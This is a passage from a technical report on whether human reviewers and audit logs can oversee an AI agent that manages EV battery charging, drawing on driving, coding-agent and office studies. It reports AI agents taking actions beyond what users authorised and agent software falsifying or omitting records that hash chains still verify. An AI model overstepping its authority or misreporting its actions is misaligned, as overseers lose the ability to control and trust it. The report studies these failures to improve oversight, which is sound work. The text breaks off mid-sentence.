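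## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch errors in time

A reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, judge it correctly and act before it is too late. The chance of managing all three is

q = P(notices) × P(judges correctly, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having judged correctly)

This probability is the q in the earlier rule for when an agent should ask a human. If each of the three steps succeeds 80% of the time, q is only 51%. The reviewer will also block some correct actions, so whether the agent and reviewer together do better than the agent alone is a separate question.

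No published trial appears to measure whether human reviewers catch an AI agent's battery or charging errors in time. In the closest study, Chan and colleagues had experts score VBFDD-Agent's maintenance advice, but planted no errors and set no deadline. *Context-Aware Agentic Power Resources Optimisation in EV using Smart2ChargeApp* (2025), which describes a charging agent, states that the work involved no human participants. The evidence below comes from driving, coding and office work, so it applies only indirectly to batteries.

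### A wrong answer in Austin

The clearest public case of remote staff giving a wrong answer is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

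The software had detected the bus and stopped the car, and the reviewer answered while the bus was still there. Only the reviewer's judgement failed, and it made the outcome worse than if the car had stayed where it was. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The wording of the question may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. A depot should avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether car 17's temperature reading is real and whether the car may resume charging.

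Drivers at the scene did no better. Four had passed the bus before the assistant answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blames earlier school bus incidents on a software release from August 2025. After stopping for a bus, the software could register the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move the car out of the way. The report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo finished updating the 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case. The report doesn't mention remote staff, and the Austin case doesn't show that they caused Waymo's other school bus incidents.

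The update may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall remedy works. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents, which could include software, staff answers or both. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo reports no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

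### Watching a system that rarely fails

The best-known case of a human monitor failing to catch an error in time is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car driving itself at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software did not correctly predict her path. The safety operator, who sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, had been looking at a phone. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

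The operator had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, so better controls would not have helped. The operator had to watch for a rare failure during hours in which nothing happened, much like the depot supervisor watching forty charging curves.

Drivers who watch the road often catch problems without being asked. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers that did not involve a planned turn, lane change or stop at a junction. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off.

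This is good evidence that human supervision can work, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The dataset contains only takeovers, so it omits every case where a driver should have stepped in and didn't. Also, the system often switches off because the driver has touched a control, so it is less surprising that the driver acted first.

The risk of a collision could keep rising after the driver acted. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time-to-collision (the time until impact if both vehicles kept their speeds) was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. The delay is longer with batteries, because a hot cell can keep heating after a supervisor stops the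 charge.

### How long drivers need to take over

Most takeover studies measure how quickly a driver responds to a request from the car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and measured response time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* splits takeover time into the time to press a button that ends automated driving and the further time to regain control of the car.

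| Data | Interval | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 cases from earlier studies, in Liang and colleagues | Takeover time | 2.72 s | Study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, in Liang and colleagues | Takeover time | 1.14 s | Manufacturer averages from 0.83 to 3.10 s |
| 540 samples, in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* | Reaction, ending with the button press | 3.12 s | 1.95 to 5.55 s |
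| The same 540 samples | From the button press to regaining control | 3.89 s | 0.05 to 21.20 s |

In the last study, drivers needed about seven seconds on average to react and regain control. Their reaction times were fairly similar (standard deviation 0.62 seconds), but the time they took to regain control varied much more (2.81 seconds). Recording only the button press would therefore leave out most of the variation.

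Takeover times are also typically skewed, according to Liang and colleagues, with a substantial minority of drivers needing much longer than the mean. Wang and Zhou cite a study in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping guarantees at least ten seconds in ordinary cases, which is more than enough for an average driver but too short for the slowest.

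Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers get more time than they are likely to need, but worsen when they get far too much. Drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm. Reviewers could dismiss a battery warning for the same reason if it comes days before any visible trouble.

Takeover requests can also come too late for a driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond what their steering systems could handle. When the cars left their lanes, they had issued requests only about half a second earlier. Even an attentive driver would usually need longer, so a poor result in such a test is stronger evidence about the warning than about the driver.

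None of these times can substitute for the depot supervisor's time, because the drivers were already at the controls and had to perform a familiar action, while the supervisor has to interpret cell data before choosing an action.

### One operator and several vehicles

Remote supervision adds the problem of divided attention. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment in which one operator handles parallel requests from several automated vehicles at road works. It compares ways of giving the vehicles instructions and measures the operators' performance. The paper also raises a question from earlier research about how many more operators are needed for the other vehicles when one of N vehicles requires an operator's full attention. The number could be as high as N − 1.

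Giving each of the depot's 40 cars its own supervisor would require 39 more people, which is impractical. With only one supervisor, automatic stops have to protect the other 39 cars while the supervisor reviews one. If each car needed one five-minute review during the seven-hour night, the supervisor would be busy for 200 of the 420 minutes, and a new alarm would have nearly an even chance of arriving during another review.

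Alerts that operators can feel may help them stay aware of the situation. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), people monitored self-driving ground vehicles and drones for hazards. Tactile alerts, with or without visual ones, gave them greater situation awareness than visual alerts alone and did not increase their workload.

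However, the study measured awareness with a questionnaire in which people rate their own understanding. An operator can feel well informed and still miss a fault. A test of whether a vibrating wristband helps the supervisor would have to count missed faults with and without it.

### What approval rates show

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Approval rates for coding agents look like strong evidence of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a 93% approval rate for requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97%.

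A high approval rate doesn't by itself show poor review. If 30 of 1,000 requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. A reviewer who refused 30 at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the bad requests. The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently don't approve everything without thinking.

Telling good reviewers from careless ones requires knowing which requests were bad, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew Anthropic was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

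Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan lacked real data like this for the simulation and had to assume how reviewers tire. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

The company was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also had little at stake because they were working in a test environment, and some would probably have been more careful with their own files. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

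People did considerably better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

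Some of the approvals in this study may not have been mistakes. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many users would welcome it. Excluding that action raises the share blocked to about 68%. Battery reviews would have similar borderline cases, such as stopping a healthy car's charge as a precaution.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. The few "never" rules, however, blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. With an "ask" rule, the person decides later, when they may be busy or trusting. For a known danger, such as charging at 55 °C, an engineer can choose "never" in advance.

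The people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action, but the two groups felt similarly in control. Supervisors' own sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have.

### Giving the reviewer more evidence

Reviewers may miss an error because the screen doesn't show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full rows into a file and asks to send that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

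A request to resume charging can be misleading in the same way. "Charge car 17 at 21 amperes" looks ordinary to a supervisor who does not know that the agent stopped charging that car an hour ago because of a lagging cell.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different screen. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
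|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing more information roughly doubled review time and cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Neither screen worked well when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each.

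An extra 20 seconds of reading matters little when a battery fault develops slowly, so the supervisor's screen should also show the agent's earlier actions on that car. But a clearer screen can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also raised their false confidence.

### Whether the reviewer improves on the agent

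The screens that helped people refuse unsafe actions also made them refuse more safe ones. Let p be the share of the agent's actions that are wrong, and r the chance that the reviewer blocks a correct one. If both kinds of error count equally, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only when

p·q > (1 − p)·r, or p > r / (q + r)

With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, q was 75.8% and r was 14.2%, so the break-even value of p, the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, is about 16%. For the other three screens, it is 15% to 16%. Reviewers like these would make an agent's decisions worse overall if fewer than about one in seven were wrong, and any usable charging agent should be wrong far less often than that.

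However, counting all errors equally makes little sense for a parked car. The earlier figures were $200,000 for a fire, $50 for a wrongly blocked charge and $5 for a review. At those figures, and ignoring the cost of waiting, the same reviewer would be worthwhile even if only about one action in 12,500 were dangerous. The reviewer can be wrong much more often than the agent and still be useful, as long as most of the reviewer's mistakes leave cars uncharged.

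This calculation assumes that q stays at 75.8% when danger is rare, which is doubtful because half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, giving the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. In the fleet example, with one real fault in 812 alarms, q had to be at least about 30% for asking to be worthwhile. The volunteers met that threshold even with the worst screen in this experiment, but Anthropic's testers, who faced one planted command among many ordinary requests, would fall below it.

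A person who reviews only what an automated check has let through may add even less. In Anthropic's study, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those (about 5%), compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Adding the human to the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The depot supervisor's success rate on all faults is therefore a poor guide to their success rate on the faults that the detector misses, which may be harder for people to catch too.

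Office work gives a similar result. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests AI agents on simulated working days. In its main human study, people given the same tasks scored 39.1% alone and 59.6% with an AI assistant. In a second, broader study, people with the assistant still scored lower than the best AI models working alone. The simulation ran at eight times normal speed, so a working day took up to an hour. This probably put people at a disadvantage, and it would be unfair to apply the result to a supervisor who can stop charging and think for an hour.

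### What people know and can do that the agent can't

The strongest case for a human reviewer is that the person may have information the software lacks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested the automated permission checks of three coding agents, including Claude Code. The checks approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the agents' authority. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the user's request or anything the agent had read.

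The 89% that Anthropic measured came from a test that used clearly dangerous commands, which would explain its apparent conflict with this finding. An automated check can detect an obviously destructive command but miss that a particular server is off limits. A colleague who knew that unwritten rule could have stopped the action. At the depot, the supervisor may know that a car hit a kerb that afternoon, or that a mechanic is working beside it, which voltage readings don't show.

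People can supply this knowledge in advance instead of one approval at a time. When the researchers wrote down the missing rules and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents proposed an action that broke them. The supervisor could likewise mark a damaged car as "do not charge" at the start of the night. Human review is still most useful for facts that nobody thought to write down or that emerge later.

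People can also step in without approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped answering routine questions and watched the work instead. Counting only approvals would miss these interruptions and make the users look careless.

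People also clearly help by physically recovering stopped cars. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo car blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion, and a deputy constable got in and drove it away. A police officer did the same with the car that blocked an ambulance in Austin, and roadside crews retrieved some of the cars stranded in the San Francisco outage. These people needed access to the cars and a way to take control, but they did not have to spot a subtle error because the stopped cars were easy to notice.

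For batteries, the equivalent would be a person who can unplug a car, keep others away from it or guide firefighters to it. The person can do these things without judging the agent correctly, and they are still useful after thermal runaway begins, when commands to the battery may no longer help.

### Training, test alarms, second reviews and written reasons

Operators have several ways to make a review more reliable, but the evidence for them is uneven.

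Training is the most common remedy for missed errors. Waymo certifies its assistants for each type of request, but a certificate shows only that someone passed a test. None of the approval experiments above compared trained reviewers with untrained ones, so they don't show how much a course in reading cell data would help. Hossain and colleagues gave everyone two practice cases, and the volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions with the best screen. A trial could measure the course's effect by giving supervisors the same recorded faults before and after it, with a deadline. Including healthy batteries would help show whether the supervisors had simply become more suspicious.

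On present evidence, test alarms are better at measuring performance than at improving it. Airport X-ray systems already insert images of fictional weapons among real bags to keep screeners alert and check their performance. Anthropic did something similar safely in its experiment by changing only the text that testers saw and never running a dangerous command. A depot could show the supervisor a recorded fault labeled as coming from a healthy car, with the buttons disconnected from that car.

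The number of test alarms needed is a practical limit. Measuring a success rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 faults, according to the earlier estimate. With one test a week each, a single supervisor would need almost two years, while a pool of ten could produce a group average in about nine weeks. Supervisors must also treat every alarm as real until the system reveals that it was a test, or they might learn to dismiss a real fault as another test.

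A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, one or both would catch 25.4%:

1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 0.254

The true figure would probably be lower, because both would tend to miss the same difficult commands. Pairing the testers with the automated check instead would have raised their result from 13.6% to 89.6%, the largest measured improvement in these experiments, although almost all of it came from the check.

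For car 17, an engineer who sees the raw readings before hearing what the supervisor decided would give a more useful second opinion than software that reads the same faulty sensor as the supervisor.

Requiring a written reason could also slow reflexive approvals. For example, the supervisor might have to select the reading that shows car 17 is safe before restarting it. None of the approval experiments above tested this, so its effect on missed battery faults is unknown. A blank comment box would be easy to defeat, since a tired person can type "sensor fault" repeatedly without checking the data. A specific question, such as whether the lagging cell kept losing voltage after the charge stopped, is harder to answer without looking. Answering it also takes longer, so it suits requests to restart a battery but not requests to stop one.

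## Audit logs and who reads them

An audit log is a time-stamped record that lets people reconstruct a decision and its circumstances. If car 17 burned at four in the morning, investigators would read the log to find out why it was still charging and whether the supervisor could have stopped it. People usually read the log too late to save the car, but an engineer who reads it can change a limit before the next night's charging.

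### What an entry has to contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for every action a software agent takes: the proposed action, the rules that applied to it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the agent's software versions, and who delegated the task. A battery log also needs the sensor values and the limits in force.

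Suppose the depot's engineer has added a rule to the safety filter. After two abnormal comparisons between cells in a row, a car may not charge until a person approves. The entry for car 17 could then look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision 17-0215, linked to the charging session and to decision 17-0210 | Agent software |
| Sensor values | 02:15:00: cell 43 at 3.742 V, pack median 3.781 V; sensor 8 at 27.1 °C, median of the others 24.1 °C; 13.6 A into the pack (21 A at the charger). Same pattern at 02:10:00 | BMS |
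| Versions | Agent 3.2, model file a41f, instructions 18; filter 2.0; BMS 7.4 | Update server |
| Active limits | Limits file 12: at most 32 A; stop at 50 °C; no charging after two abnormal cell comparisons without approval | Filter |
| Proposed command | 02:15:04: lower the current from 21 A to 10 A for five minutes. Stated reason: "probable sensor fault" | Agent software |
| Filter change | 02:15:04: 10 A becomes 0 A under rule 3 | Filter |
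| Executed command | 02:15:05: charger accepts 0 A. 02:15:09: meter reads 0.0 A | Charger |
| Escalation | 02:15:05: "May car 17 resume charging at 10 A?" Displayed at 02:15:15 | Operator's system |
| What the supervisor saw | Copy of the screen: an hour of readings for cell 43 and its neighbours, the proposed command and the filter change. No balancing history | Operator's system |
| Answer | 02:20:15: "No. Keep off charge and call the engineer", from the supervisor's login | Operator's system |

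The log should include the exact question, because an answer like the "No" in the Austin school bus case can be meaningless without it.

The agent also needs to write an entry when it changes nothing or dismisses a warning. With one entry per car every five minutes, the depot produces 3,360 a night. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that auditors must be able to tell a missing record from a period when nothing happened. Because entries are written at fixed times, a missing entry 17-0220 means that the logging failed. Tallam also argues that no one should ever edit a finished record. If a workshop later finds a loose sensor in car 17, the engineer adds a new entry that refers to the old one.

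A log with fixed fields is much easier to search than one written in free text. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched synthetic logs for the decisions of safety rules, every result from the structured fields was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from a text search.

### Why a stated reason is not proof of a cause

A language model generates the reason for a command as text, just as it generates the command itself, so the reason may not describe what produced the command. For example, Chan and colleagues' fast-charging agent could give the plausible reason that it lowered the current to protect an ageing battery, even though it normally receives no measurement of the battery's age.

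An investigator can test an agent's stated reason by rerunning the same model with one input changed. If the agent still proposes 10 amperes for car 17 after the temperature difference is removed, that difference probably didn't determine the choice. The test requires the exact inputs, settings and model version, and several runs if the model's output varies. It can show which inputs mattered, but it doesn't fully explain the decision.

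Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's reasoning to keep. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes reasoning traces in its decision records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out because traces vary between models and can expose private or proprietary information, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log them. For the depot, the agent's short reason is worth keeping if it appeared on the supervisor's screen, because a reason such as "Probable sensor fault" may have influenced the supervisor's answer even if it did not influence the agent's command.

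### Clocks in the car, cloud and charger

If the car's clock were 90 seconds slow, the BMS would stamp the 02:15:00 reading as 02:13:30, and the agent would appear to have waited 94 seconds before responding. If the clock were 90 seconds fast, the agent would appear to have responded before the reading was taken.

A quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or almost a minute a month. Chargers can correct their clocks from the network's central system, and cars can use satellite or mobile signals. Each device should also log when it last corrected its clock and by how much. Message numbers also preserve the order of events when the times are unreliable.

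### Records that vehicles and chargers already keep

Existing recording rules cover parts of the depot's night, but none covers the whole decision.

| Record | Contents | When it records | How long it lasts | Who can read it | Missing for a battery agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash event recorder | Speed, braking and restraints around a crash | A sudden change in speed, or an airbag firing | Until a later event overwrites it, unless the recorder has locked it | Investigators with a reading tool | Charging, cell data, date and time |
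| EU automated-driving storage | Requests to remote staff, their input, failures and emergency stops | While automated driving is active | Oldest data goes first; six months' capacity recommended | People with a legal right of access, through the diagnostic port | Charging while parked; cell data; what staff saw |
| China's remote monitoring | Vehicle and battery readings, and alarms | Throughout operation, with more detail around serious alarms | In the car until it reconnects, then on outside platforms | The company and public authorities | Proposed commands, filter changes and human answers |
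| Charger log | Current, energy, session times and charger faults | During sessions and when the charger's status changes | As long as the network operator chooses | Mainly the network operator | Cell data and the BMS's reasons for limiting current |
| EU battery passport | Identity, state of health, cycles and harmful events | From sale, with later updates | Until the battery is recycled | The public, people with a legitimate interest and authorities, each with different access | Individual decisions and detailed readings |

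UN Regulation No. 160 governs crash recorders. Its 2021 text on EUR-Lex requires the recorder to log sensor failures, and this information would be just as useful in a battery log. A proposal in UNECE's *UN R160* (2026) would exclude vehicle identity, location, user information, date and time from the regulation's scope. UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* gives March 2027 and November 2028 as the dates for the next two steps in developing the recorder rules.

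*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) comes closer to what an agent needs. As adopted, it requires driverless vehicles to record each event's reason, position, software version and time, with the time accurate to one second. That is precise enough to study a supervisor who takes five minutes to respond, but not a short circuit that lasts milliseconds. It recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps over six months, or about 14 a day. A charging agent that logged 84 decisions a night would fill that storage in 30 nights. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

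New UN rules would extend such recording to more countries. Under these rules, vehicles must store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends detailed data around events such as collisions, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to require images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it. This 14-second window is much better suited to a collision than to a battery fault that develops over hours.

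China's monitoring system is the best existing source of records on the battery itself. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specifications for remote service and management system for electric vehicles* (2025), which took effect on 1 December 2025, describes a system that links a terminal in the car to a company platform and a public one. *GB/T 32960.4-2025* (2025) includes a test for serious faults or thermal alarms that occur while the car is offline. When the car reconnects, it must immediately send the missing data, with readings at least once a second from 30 seconds before the alarm until the alarm ends. A similar requirement would have helped at the Victorian Big Battery only if the monitoring equipment had stayed powered.

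Charger logs depend more on local rules and on the operator. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification for data acquisition of electric vehicle charging security monitoring platform* (2024), in force since 1 February 2025, is a local standard for the data that the city's charging-safety platform collects. The EU's 2023 battery regulation set 18 February 2027 as the start date for the battery passport. The depot's engineer could learn from the passport that car 17 had an earlier accident, but not what the agent did at 2:15.

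### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and changing the data almost always changes the code. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the previous one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the two pieces of data before calculating the code. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) uses a chain like this for a robot's decisions to accept an action, reject it or ask for approval.

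A toy version needs only the current in each entry. Start with h₀ = 0, multiply the previous code by 7, add the current, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. For three entries of 21, 10 and 0 amperes:

1. h₁ = 21
2. h₂ = 7 × 21 + 10 = 157, which leaves 60
3. h₃ = 7 × 60 + 0 = 420, which leaves 32

Someone then changes the second entry from 10 to 0 to hide that the agent's goal was to keep charging. The second code should now be 50 and the third 59, but the log still contains 60 and 32. Real systems use much longer codes, so finding a different entry with the same code is impractical.

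A person who controls the whole log could replace the old codes with 50 and 59, and only an outsider who had kept a copy of the code 32 would notice. *AuthGuard-R* therefore signs the latest code at intervals or deposits it with a separate service. If the depot sent its latest code to its insurer every morning, nobody could secretly rewrite the entries from an earlier night, though someone could still rewrite the current night's entries before morning.

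A hash chain doesn't show whether a log entry was true when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on the software that runs coding agents and writes their records. They made one program falsify its record during 28 runs, either by leaving out a reply from the model or by adding a sentence the model had never produced, and the hash chain verified every time. Another widely used program, which they had not altered, left out some of the model's requests to use tools in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

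### A second record

Reading a log carefully is a poor way to find such falsifications. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and had three people read each copy. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. The researchers did far better by comparing each record with a second log of the traffic to and from the agent, kept by separate software. In one set of tests, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

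A second record is easier to obtain for charging, because the charger's meter measures the energy the car received. If the agent's log records that car 17 stopped charging at 2:15, but the meter shows another 4.8 kilowatt-hours delivered by 3:15, one of the two is wrong. The comparison is most convincing when different organisations control the agent and the meter.

A meter can't show whether a person approved a restart. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an agent that emails a document after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent logs the click, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that email. The depot could avoid this problem by keeping approvals on a server that the agent can't write to. Each approval would name the car, the maximum current and the expiry time.

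Suppose the depot then claims that a person approves every restart of a suspect battery. Under Zhao's rules, an auditor could reach three verdicts:

- *Contradicted:* the meter shows a restart of a suspect battery, and a complete approval log contains no matching approval.
- *Supported:* independent records cover every such restart, and each has a valid approval.
- *Undecidable:* a necessary record is missing, for example because the server lost its data for that hour.

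Proving the claim requires complete records, because a single bad restart would disprove it. Even with complete records, an approval doesn't show that the supervisor understood the cell data.

### Sampling, near misses and trends

A log contributes to oversight only if someone reads it and can act on what they find. The simplest method is to review random decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the chance that n random reviews include at least one wrong decision is

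1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3,000 (2,995 exactly). The depot produces that many entries in one night. Reviewing them at one minute each would take the engineer 50 hours, or about eight minutes a day for a year.

A reviewer may not recognise a wrong decision even when it is in the sample. If reviewers recognise 60% of errors, the number of entries they need to read rises to about 5,000. If they recognise 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it rises to about 22,000. For an error that occurs once in a million decisions, even a perfect reviewer would need to read about three million entries, almost two and a half years of the depot's output. Random sampling is useful for measuring ordinary mistakes, but it will probably miss a rare mistake that starts a fire.

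The engineer should also read the entries most likely to show a problem: commands that the filter changed, warnings that the agent dismissed, and near misses, such as an answer that arrived just before its deadline. The random sample is still necessary, because a confident mistake may not produce any of these signs. The engineer can't estimate the overall error rate from the selected entries, since they were chosen for being unusual.

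Trends can reveal a problem that looks harmless in any one entry. If the filter normally changes 0.5% of commands, the depot should expect about 17 changes a night. If the changes are independent, chance alone would rarely push the number above 30, so 50 changes after an update would be a good reason to return to the previous version. A fall to zero should also be investigated, because the filter may have stopped running. The manufacturer can make the same comparison across many depots and notice a bad update that affects only a few cars at each.

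AI models can help sort these entries. In Dai and colleagues' main tests, three models correctly named the fault that a coding agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. An engineer could use such a model to find entries worth reading, but shouldn't rely on it to certify the log.

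### Storage and privacy

One depot's logs need little storage. If each reading contains 96 voltages and 24 temperatures at two bytes each, recording all forty cars every second for seven hours takes about 242 megabytes a night, or 88 gigabytes a year. The hash chain and related data in Bindschaedler and colleagues' system would add only 512 bytes per decision.

A manufacturer that recorded data from 100,000 cars every second around the clock would collect about two terabytes a day and have to pay to transmit it. Saving detailed data only around alarms is much cheaper, but it would miss the slow changes that precede some internal short circuits. A reasonable compromise is to keep full readings for a few months and daily summaries of the differences between cells for the life of the battery.

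Keeping logs for a long time puts privacy at risk. A private owner's charging history can reveal when they are at home, and the depot's log records how quickly a supervisor answers each question. If managers use those times to judge staff, supervisors may answer faster and check less. But deleting logs early could destroy the only evidence of a defect that takes years to appear.

Some of this conflict has a technical solution. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that erases old personal data but keeps the codes calculated from it, so the chain can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, which lets an auditor read three entries out of a thousand without seeing the rest. This protection is weaker if a court orders the operator to hand over the key used to derive the keys for a whole group of entries.

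Removing too many identifying details can also make a record less useful. A crash record without a date or vehicle identity protects the owner's privacy, but investigators would struggle to match it with the charger's log.

### Who controls access

Manufacturers have legitimate reasons to restrict access to battery data. The data can reveal trade secrets, outsiders may misinterpret it, and a badly designed connection could let an intruder reach the battery management system. The security risk is a stronger reason to stop outsiders from sending commands than to deny them a copy of the readings.

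The case for outside access is strongest after a fire, when the manufacturer may be responsible and may also hold the only cell data. The public learns little when companies choose what to release, as shown by the battery recalls and the robotaxi companies' refusal to disclose how often their cars need help. A hash chain doesn't solve this because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, publishing a code proves that a record existed but doesn't make it available.

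Access rules are still uneven. OICA, the carmakers' international association, raised the lack of common rules on retrieving automated-driving data in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), and noted that some countries also wanted location data. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* now calls for retrieval through an interface that follows a publicly available standard.

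The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, with some protection for trade secrets. This right covers readily available readings but not information a company infers from them. The depot might therefore be entitled to cell 43's voltage but not to the manufacturer's estimate of its fire risk. A fleet operator can ask for both in the purchase contract, along with a continuous copy of the readings on a server the manufacturer doesn't control.

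## Legal duties of human oversight

As of December 2026, none of the oversight laws compared here requires a person to approve or monitor an AI agent's battery decisions. Germany, California and China have rules for the people who oversee driverless cars, but those rules are about driving. The EU has a general law on human oversight of AI, but it doesn't apply yet and will affect vehicles only indirectly.

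### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 is its rule on human oversight. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. In the consolidated text from July 2026, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

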